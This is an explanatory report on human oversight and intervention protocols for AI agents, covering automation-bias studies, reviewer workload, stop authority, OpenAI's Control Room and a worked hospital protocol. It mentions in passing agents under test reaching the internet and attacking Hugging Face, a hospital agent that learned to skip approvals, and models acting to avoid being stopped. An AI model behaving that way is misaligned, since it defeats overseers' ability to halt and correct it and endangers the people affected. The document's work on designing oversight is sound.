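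Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But it suggests that knowing a model can be wrong gives doctors only weak protection against its errors.

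Over-reliance is partly reasonable. If a system is nearly always right, a busy person does well to spend attention elsewhere, and each day without a mishap reinforces the habit. Sterz and colleagues discuss one remedy, having people reach their own judgement before they see the system's. The pharmacist would work out the dose from the doctor's note before the screen showed the agent's figure. This takes longer, so the hospital would need more pharmacists or fewer orders per shift. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the bias asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The firm that provides the agent has to make it possible for the pharmacist to stay aware of the bias, but the hospital decides how many orders she checks in an hour.

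### Overriding the system

An overseer who resists the system's advice still has to be right when she departs from it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone outperformed the people alone. When the people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

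Green reports that London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed them to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. In several places they also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Even where the requirement applies, two officers who both trust the system too much may confirm the same wrong match.

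There is also evidence that overriding can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect, Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool did not take into account. This fits the pooled experiments, since people seem to add most when they have relevant information that the system lacks.

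The research on overriding mostly measures average accuracy across many ordinary decisions, which is harder than enforcing some red lines. To enforce the opioid line, the pharmacist only has to see that an order contains an opioid and that nobody has approved it. She does not have to predict anything better than the agent does. Checking whether the dose is right for the patient is closer to what the experiments tested.

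### Taking over in time

Article 14's last requirement is that the overseer can stop the system, "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Researchers have studied the speed of human intervention most thoroughly in automated driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers on a simulated motorway to resume control from the automation when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and those who had been reading took about 6.1 seconds. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

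*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019), found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a device. Even after taking the wheel, drivers in a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014) needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

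A designer therefore has to plan for the slowest plausible overseer, since a warning timed for the median response comes too late for half the people. The warning in the Tempe crash came too late for any driver. Overseers of software agents usually need longer than drivers, because a driver can look up and see the road, while an engineer who gets an alarm may have to read dozens of earlier steps to find out what the agent is doing. She can stop the agent first and investigate later if stopping it does little damage. At the hospital, that requires staff who can process orders by hand at night.

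### Missing what is rare

AI systems should rarely cross red lines, and that rarity makes crossings harder for people to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

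Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had become used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect nearly disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues then found that the effect remained in more cluttered images even when volunteers could correct their answers. In 2013 they found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. The effect is probably real for difficult searches, though an "undo" option is easy to add and seems worth having.

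These experiments used images, but Anthropic has since run a similar test on people who approve the actions of an AI agent. For most of its history, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users for permission before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

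The decline could come from fatigue, habit or the rarity of danger, and the study's design does not separate these causes. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, although not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

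Combining the automated check with the testers' review would have helped very little, because the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the check let through. A person who saw only the commands that passed the check might pay closer attention to each one, but the test gives no reason to expect them to catch most of the dangerous ones. Visual-search research suggests making targets less rare, for example by planting test cases among the real ones.

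### How people supervise AI agents

Outside experiments, Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts, Anthropic reported in August 2026. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve. But many users had stopped reviewing some or all commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking.

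When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans come up less often than prompts, and users can judge them against what they wanted. Some of these rejections will reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people still exercise judgement when they have a real decision to make.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work from a user message until it next stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder, a news site, emphasised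 that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new ones.

Anthropic's interpretation may be right, but people mostly interrupted for mundane reasons. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17%. Neither shows whether the same people would notice a dangerous action. The comparison by experience also does not track the same users over time, so some of the difference may arise because people who are comfortable with automatic approval are more likely to keep using the product.

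On Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. All of these figures cover one company's products. Claude itself made many of the classifications, and Anthropic could not see checks that its customers carried out elsewhere.

### How many reviewers oversight takes

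Many people stop approving individual actions because there are too many of them. The number of reviewers a deployer needs at any moment is

(agents × actions per hour × seconds per review) ÷ (3,600 × share of each hour spent reviewing).

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action. The agents take 12,000 actions an hour, which would take 100 hours to review. If people can review attentively for 45 minutes of each hour, the company needs 134 reviewers on duty, or about two for every three agents. To cover nights and weekends with people working 40-hour weeks, it would have to employ about 560. Few companies would buy agents on those terms, so deployers review less.

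| What people review | Actions an hour | Time for each | Reviewers on duty | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 12,000 | 30 seconds | 134 | Whatever tired reviewers overlook |
| A random 10% | 1,200 | 30 seconds | 14 | At least nine in ten harmful actions |
| Irreversible actions only | 96 | 30 seconds | 2 | Harm done through reversible steps |
| Irreversible actions, in depth | 96 | 5 minutes | 11 | The same, but with fewer oversights |

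The figure of 96 comes from Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of actions on its public interface appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of that traffic was software engineering, where people can undo most things. The irreversible share would be much higher in a hospital, since nobody can take back a drug after a patient receives it.

Random sampling works for faults that recur. If an agent makes the same mistake 20 times, a 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one instance (1 − 0.9²⁰). The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, and if reviewers catch only 13.6% of the bad actions they read, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of discovering it falls to about 24%. A single harmful action has at most a 10% chance of being in the sample, so sampling is a poor way to enforce a red line that must never be crossed. It is better suited to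 checking whether the other safeguards work.

Reviewing only irreversible actions puts human attention where mistakes do the most harm, and gives the reviewer ten times as long for each decision. But a person or program first has to label the actions correctly. If the labelling misses 5% of the irreversible ones, about five an hour go through unseen. An agent can also do serious harm through steps that each look reversible. The hospital agent that learned to skip approvals only changed a list, which anyone could have changed back, but the fatal order then went out without review. So the deployer should also review changes to the safeguards, even when those changes are easy to undo.

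A third option is to let the system choose which cases a person sees. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set contains one answer, the decision goes ahead. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. But the guarantee holds only on average, so the machine could still be confidently wrong about an unusual case, such as reading a smudged "2" as "20".

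### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Green argues more broadly that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He found that almost none rested on evidence that people can do what the rules expect. If people can't, the rules provide a false sense of security, and agencies adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

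The rules also move blame downwards. An agency's leaders choose the algorithm and a vendor builds it, but the official who uses it makes the "final decision". Leaders can then praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the official when they don't, which makes the official a moral crumple zone. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

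In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a score predicting reoffending as long as the score did not determine the sentence. He points out that the score is useless if the judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway. If it changes the sentence, its quality matters, and reminding the judge that they have discretion does not make the score better.

Sterz and colleagues reply that critics and supporters have both argued without first defining effective oversight. They think it would be premature to reject oversight as such, because results are mixed, some operators do catch errors, and researchers have learned more about when they do. Their four conditions also bear on Green's complaint about blame, because investigators who applied them would clear an official who had no real means of preventing the harm.

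Another reply is that errors remain when the person is removed. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its testers, but it still passed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, and the company continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Green would not leave decisions to algorithms either. He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

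That proposal also seems right for red lines, and it is more demanding than Article 14, which requires oversight measures but doesn't specify how to show that they work. Its weakness is that the evidence has to match the job. A study showing that officials are poor at predicting reoffending is little evidence of whether a pharmacist can spot an unapproved opioid. A deployer would have to test its own overseers on its own system, under their actual workload.

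### The nH Predict case

Even a capable overseer with enough time can fail if the employer punishes intervention. NaviHealth, a company owned by the health insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages care after hospital stays and used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. In 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, investigated how staff used these estimates. They relied on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*.

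KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarises an investigation in which reporters found that the company pressed its medical staff to cut off payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm's calculations, although UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide. The reporters' entry for the Online Journalism Awards adds that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that employees who did not comply risked losing their jobs.

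Such a target leaves very little room for judgement. Suppose a team handles 100 patients and the program predicts 20 days for each, or 2,000 days in total. A one per cent allowance is 20 days, which four patients who need five extra days each would use up. After that, an employee who extends one stay has to shorten another or miss the target.

On this account, the staff could understand the output and depart from it, which covers much of what Article 14 requires, but the employer weakened their motive to do so. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in hiring, where one person must both correct unfair rankings and deliver the highest-ranked candidates. They also warn that people who have to justify every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that people are more likely to have fitting intentions when their work is motivating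 and satisfying, which is hard to achieve under a threat of dismissal.

UnitedHealth disputes the central allegation. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services division, has said the tool does not make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. Patients and their families are suing in Minnesota, and no court has yet decided who is right. The surviving claims concern contract and good faith, because the insurer's own documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case may therefore depend on whether a person who nominally decides, but has strong reasons never to disagree with a program, is actually making the decision.

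An order of 9 March 2026 in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) shows what evidence might settle what reviewers can do in practice. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the insurer to produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline, going back to November 2017, for the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. She also ordered documents on the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth and on how its internal AI Review Board had overseen the program. She did not require the insurer to hand over the program's source code or data.

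The order cites a US Senate investigation of October 2024, which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase does not prove that the denials were wrong or that the program caused them, since a company that hires a firm to control costs might deny more claims even without an algorithm. The staff records could help show whether the program or cost control led to the increase, especially if they show how often employees departed from a prediction and what happened to those who did. The parties were still gathering evidence on 1 September 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the defendants amend their answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

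## What an intervention protocol must specify

An intervention protocol specifies what triggers human action, who acts, what they may do, how fast, and what happens if nobody does. It should also specify which evidence to keep, whom to tell, and when the system may start again. The protocol can also give employees written permission to depart from a program's estimate, which those who risk their jobs by doing so need before a disagreement starts.

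### Trigger and detector

The trigger is the event that obliges somebody to act. It can be the red line itself or an earlier warning line. In both cases the protocol must specify what action follows, because people can notice a signal and do nothing. In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI saw that agents under test had reached the open internet, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

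A single trigger is often inadequate because it prompts the same response to a faint suspicion as to a near-certain red-line crossing. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes two thresholds for tests of AI agents. When the estimated risk of a crossing passes the lower threshold, the run pauses for independent review. When it passes the higher threshold, the control system blocks the action and ends all related runs. The evaluators would set both thresholds beforehand and check how many false stops and missed crossings they produce.

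The detector is the program or person that recognises the trigger. It should not depend on anything that the agent or a faulty update can change. The pharmacist's screen did not meet this requirement because it relied on the approval list that the update had altered. The protocol must also specify what happens if the detector or the stop mechanism breaks down. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a service that authorises every request its research jobs make to a model. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the models refuse all requests, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

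### First responder, deputy and stop authority

The protocol should name one person who answers the alarm and a deputy who takes over if that person does not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) instead describes paging the safety, security and research teams together for the most serious alerts. This brings in more expertise quickly, but each team may assume that another is handling the problem, and it is unclear who decides if they disagree.

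A protocol must also ensure that someone can respond to an alert at any hour. In October 2026, only alerts from frontier training could wake an OpenAI employee at any hour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). Most other alerts reached people only during working hours, and the company had switched off paging for its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent, because of the number of false alarms.

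The first responder needs stop authority, the power to halt the system without first getting permission, at least when the halt would cause little disruption and be easy to undo. An organisation can reserve a full shutdown for someone more senior if a pause stays in effect until that person decides. The protocol should specify who may overrule a stop and require them to do it in writing. It should also protect a responder who stops the system in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Without that protection, the responder would be no safer than naviHealth's staff were, according to the reporters.

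Raftari uses public accounts of the 2026 incidents to propose dividing these duties among four roles in an AI evaluation. The model's provider names a program owner, who is accountable for the evaluation, and the evaluator names an owner for the test environment. A security lead checks that the containment works and has the authority to stop the test. An incident lead coordinates notification, evidence preservation and repairs. The proposal's main strength is that the person who can stop the test is not the person who needs its results. Raftari lets small teams combine roles, but they would lose this advantage if the program owner were also the security lead.

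### The ladder of actions

A responder who can only leave the system running or switch it off will hesitate to switch it off. The protocol should therefore offer a range of actions, listed here from least to most disruptive.

| Action | What it does | At the hospital | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Limits how often the agent can act | The agent sends one order a minute | One bad order is enough to do harm |
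| Withdraw permissions | Removes particular tools, data or powers | The agent can no longer order opioids | The agent may find another route |
| Pause | Stops new actions but keeps the agent's working state | All orders wait in a queue | Urgent orders wait too |
| Isolate | Cuts the agent's connections to other systems | The agent cannot reach patient records or the pharmacy | Anything that relies on the agent fails |
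| Roll back | Restores an earlier version | The firm reinstalls last month's software | The old version may have faults of its own |
| Shut down | Ends the program and cancels its passwords | Wards order on paper | Slowest to reverse, and may erase evidence |

The protocol should specify which action each trigger calls for, so that responders do not have to escalate one step at a time. Rolling back differs from the other actions because it changes the system instead of restraining it, so it is safer to pause the system first.

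Some AI models have acted in tests to avoid being stopped (Gruetzemacher, 2026), so a stop must not depend on the system's cooperation. With Control Room, for example, the software that runs the model checks each research job's identification number with Control Room before producing output. Once somebody terminates the job, the model produces nothing more for it, whatever the job's own code does. OpenAI placed the check there partly because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. But refusing further output would not necessarily end a program that the agent had already started on another machine, so somebody would also have to isolate that machine.

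### Time limit and default

A protocol must specify how long the responder has and what happens by default when that time runs out. At OpenAI, the teams that receive a critical alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule rightly favors pausing when there is doubt. However, a person still had to order the pause, so an alert that everyone missed could presumably leave the agent running. In late October, the company was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

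### Evidence, notification and restart

Investigators need the exact model version, the agent's actions, the records it used and the settings in force. Restarting or rolling back a system can destroy all of these, so the protocol should require someone to copy them first. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The copy should include the times of the alarm, the first response and the stop, which show whether the protocol was fast enough.

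The list of people to notify should start with those who can still reduce the harm. At the hospital, these are the doctor and nurse looking after the patient, then the software firm, because other hospitals may be running the same update. Legal deadlines for notifying regulators also apply.

An intervention protocol must specify restart conditions because the pressure to resume begins as soon as the system stops. Raftari would require evidence that the organisation has fixed the cause, not only the last fault somebody noticed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided job by job which could resume. On 18 August a significant number were still paused pending stronger safeguards. The company paused training of its most capable models again in September, after one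 of them reached the internet through a configuration error. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. That condition addresses the cause because the models no longer have a route to the internet that could be misconfigured.

### The timing condition

A protocol can contain all of these parts and still be too slow. It works only if

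time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to execute < time to irreversible harm,

with both sides measured from the moment the trigger event occurs.

If an agent acts every two seconds and a person needs three minutes to review an alarm, the agent takes 90 actions during the review. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions on its public API are irreversible. At that rate, if irreversible actions occur at random, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of the 90 is irreversible (1 − 0.992⁹⁰). An agent that is doing something it should not may well take irreversible actions more often than that.

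OpenAI's published figures suggest how long a well-resourced company might take to stop a model. Its most serious alerts usually reach people within 15 minutes. The teams then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop the model. At these limits, the process takes about 45 minutes, during which the same agent would take nearly 1,400 actions. People can respond much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the September incident, monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a protocol must also work when people respond more slowly.

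Different fixes shorten different terms, and some lengthen the time available instead.

| Term | What improves it |
|---|---|
| Detect | Checking actions as they happen instead of reading logs later |
| Diagnose | Showing the responder which rule the agent broke and its last few steps |
| Decide | Giving the responder stop authority in advance, and setting a default |
| Execute | Placing the stop at a point that every action must pass through |
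| Time to harm | Slowing the agent, delaying irreversible actions, or moving the warning line earlier |

Slowing the agent to one action every 30 seconds would cut the 90 actions to six. Pausing the agent first and diagnosing afterwards helps more, because the agent does nothing while paused and the time to diagnose and decide no longer counts against the deadline. This is practical when a pause causes little disruption. For example, a monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

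### When a stop must be automatic

If a competent and alert person could not act before the harm becomes irreversible, a machine has to order the stop. Assigning the stop to a person anyway only provides someone to blame. If even a machine can't act in time, as when the agent does the harm by sending a single message in under a second, the system must hold the action until a person or a separate program approves it.

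When a stop is automatic, the decision is made before the event by whoever chooses its trigger, and responsibility should move to that person. They had control, because they could have set the trigger lower, and unlike the person on duty, they had time to consider the consequences. Uber made this kind of decision when it built a one-second delay into the Tempe car, though prosecutors charged only the driver.

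The protocol should record who approved the trigger, what evidence they had, and how many missed red-line crossings and false stops they expected, because the engineer who enters the trigger value may have had little say in it. A manager who switches off an automatic stop because it interrupts work becomes responsible for what it would have prevented. The person on duty is still responsible for anything the protocol leaves to her, such as checking the system before restarting it.

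### Knight Capital

In 2012, a program that did not learn or plan caused Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of them.

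The program was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required anyone to check the installation, and nobody did. On 1 August the switch activated the old code on that server. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders.

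The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and produced over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold short. It lost about $10 million a minute on average.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the position exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

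Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so its technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. This mistake would have cost little under a protocol that required halting the router before any rollback.

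An automatic stop would almost certainly have met the timing condition. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a stop set that low might have interrupted ordinary trading. But a stop set at $200 million would still have halted the router in about 80 seconds. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

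Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule of 2010. The SEC brought proceedings against the company, not the technician who missed a server. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset limits, and their chief executives to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's certificate was defective because it mentioned only that the firm had "processes" to comply. A similar duty for AI would require a named executive to certify the triggers before any incident.

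The SEC also criticised how Knight had responded to an earlier failure. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A good restart condition would have required it to do so.

### When stopping does harm

Disconnecting the router would have left some customers' orders unfilled, a minor harm in Knight's case. In other cases, stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash. If the hospital switches off its ordering agent at three in the morning, patients may wait for antibiotics or insulin while one pharmacist processes every order by hand.

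Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm a stop would prevent, and F the loss a false stop would cause. Stopping is worthwhile if p × H > (1 − p) × F, which means p must exceed F ÷ (F + H).

Suppose the hospital judges a missed overdose to be 1,000 times as bad as mistakenly delaying one opioid order, and halting the whole agent to be 100 times as bad as that delay. Holding the one order is then justified if more than about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, while halting the agent is justified only if more than 1 in 11 is real. Because the hospital can act on weaker evidence when the stop is narrower, designers should make narrow stops possible before they try to perfect the detector.

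Weighing consequences this way does not make the red line negotiable, because it only concerns how to respond to an alarm that may be false. The numbers are guesses, and a hospital that has never run its wards without the agent will probably underestimate F.

The same reasoning applies when the detector fails. Control Room blocks every request when it breaks down, which suits research, where the main harm is a lost day of work. Blocking every medicine order when a detector fails could kill someone. The hospital should block only the orders that the failed detector was supposed to check, and keep a way to get urgent medicines without the agent.

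### Published proposals

Few proposals for frontier AI go into this much detail. In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks. They recommend defined escalation protocols, regular exercises, and rapid, flexible containment. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem, so the timing condition applies here too, on a much larger scale.

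Gruetzemacher starts from the point where a system is already outside human control, and divides the response into containing the system and then neutralising the threat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs on a scale that runs to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Isolated incidents in deployed systems are at Level 2, and measurable harm is a sign of Level 4. A government could use this scale to decide how worried to be about the industry, but it would be a poor trigger for the operator of one system, who has to act before there is harm to measure.

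Governments have begun to plan too. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is written for policymakers who want to prepare for an incident.

OpenAI has published more about conditions for continuing. On 29 September 2026, during its training pause, it released guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. They include a priority alert to a person on call and an automatic pause before a run leads to harm. OpenAI also described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe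 to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. OpenAI conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even so, by November every research job in which a model acted as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. A safety case for such a job ought to include the timing condition, with measured times for each term, because a claim that people can intervene is otherwise hard to check.

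General standards help mainly with organisation. A hospital could follow them without having decided who responds to an alarm at night. The cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Its AI risk framework treats governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk as continuous activities. Raftari considers these categories useful but not detailed enough for testing highly capable agents. OpenAI also cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as an influence on its approach.

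### A protocol for the hospital's agent

Suppose a patient could receive a dose as soon as ten minutes after the agent releases the order. If the pharmacist needs four minutes to notice an alert, five to compare the order with the doctor's note, one to decide and two to reach the ward, she takes twelve minutes, which is too long. A program in the pharmacy's dispensing system can hold the order within five seconds, so the first stop has to be automatic.

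The program identifies opioids by their ingredients, not from the agent's approval list, so it would have caught both the order that got through after the faulty update and the one from the agent that learned to skip approvals. It would not catch a wrong dose that a pharmacist had approved. Catching that needs a separate check. The times below are illustrative, and the hospital would have to measure its own.

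| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Red line | The agent must never release an opioid order before a pharmacist approves it |
| Warning line | A change to the approval list without the chief pharmacist's signature |
| Detector | A program in the dispensing system, separate from the agent, which checks every order against the national medicines catalogue and the register of approvals, and every change to the list against the register of signatures. The hospital's IT department maintains it |
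| Who sets the triggers | The chief pharmacist, who signs for them and reviews them every year |
| Automatic stop | At either line, the dispensing system holds any unapproved opioid order and withdraws the agent's permission to order opioids. If the agent still sends one, the system disconnects the agent and wards order on paper |
| First responder and deputy | The duty pharmacist named on the rota, then the pharmacist on call at home |
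| Stop authority | Either of them may take any step below without asking. Only the chief pharmacist may overrule them, in writing. Nobody may discipline them for a false stop made in good faith |
| Further steps | Hold all the agent's orders except those on a list of urgent medicines; disconnect the agent and order on paper; ask the firm to restore a tested version |
| Time limit | The duty pharmacist answers within 5 minutes, or the deputy within another 5. They choose the next step within 30 minutes of the alarm |
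| If nobody answers | Opioid orders through the agent stay blocked and other orders continue. The system phones the night manager, who calls in another pharmacist |
| If the detector fails | The dispensing system releases no opioid that the agent has ordered |
| Urgent pain relief | A doctor orders directly, and two nurses check the dose and take it from the ward's locked stock |
| Evidence | Before any rollback, the duty pharmacist saves the order, the scanned note, the agent's log, the software version, the approval list and the alarm times to storage that nobody can edit |
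| People to notify | The patient's doctor and nurse at once, the software firm within an hour, the hospital's safety officer by morning, and the authorities within their legal deadlines |
| Restart | The chief pharmacist signs after the firm has explained the cause, the agent has passed a test order for every opioid in the catalogue, and pharmacists have checked all its orders for 24 hours |

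## Who has the authority to order a stop

The hospital's duty pharmacist can stop one ordering agent on her own authority, and OpenAI's on-call teams can pause individual training jobs. Halting the training or release of a whole model is a bigger decision, because a company can lose months of work and its lead over competitors. Senior management makes that decision at the leading developers, and few people outside the company can force a halt.

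### Who decides inside a developer

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs under the Preparedness Framework. Management can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

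In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Its members also sit on the full board, so its independence was unclear, according to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee. A power to delay releases also doesn't cover models still being tested, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were. The Preparedness Framework's Critical level partly fills this gap because it applies during development.

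Anthropic's policy gives a central role to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the May 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. Anthropic says that since 29 April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. These powers help them find out about a problem, but to stop a training run they would have to persuade management or the directors.

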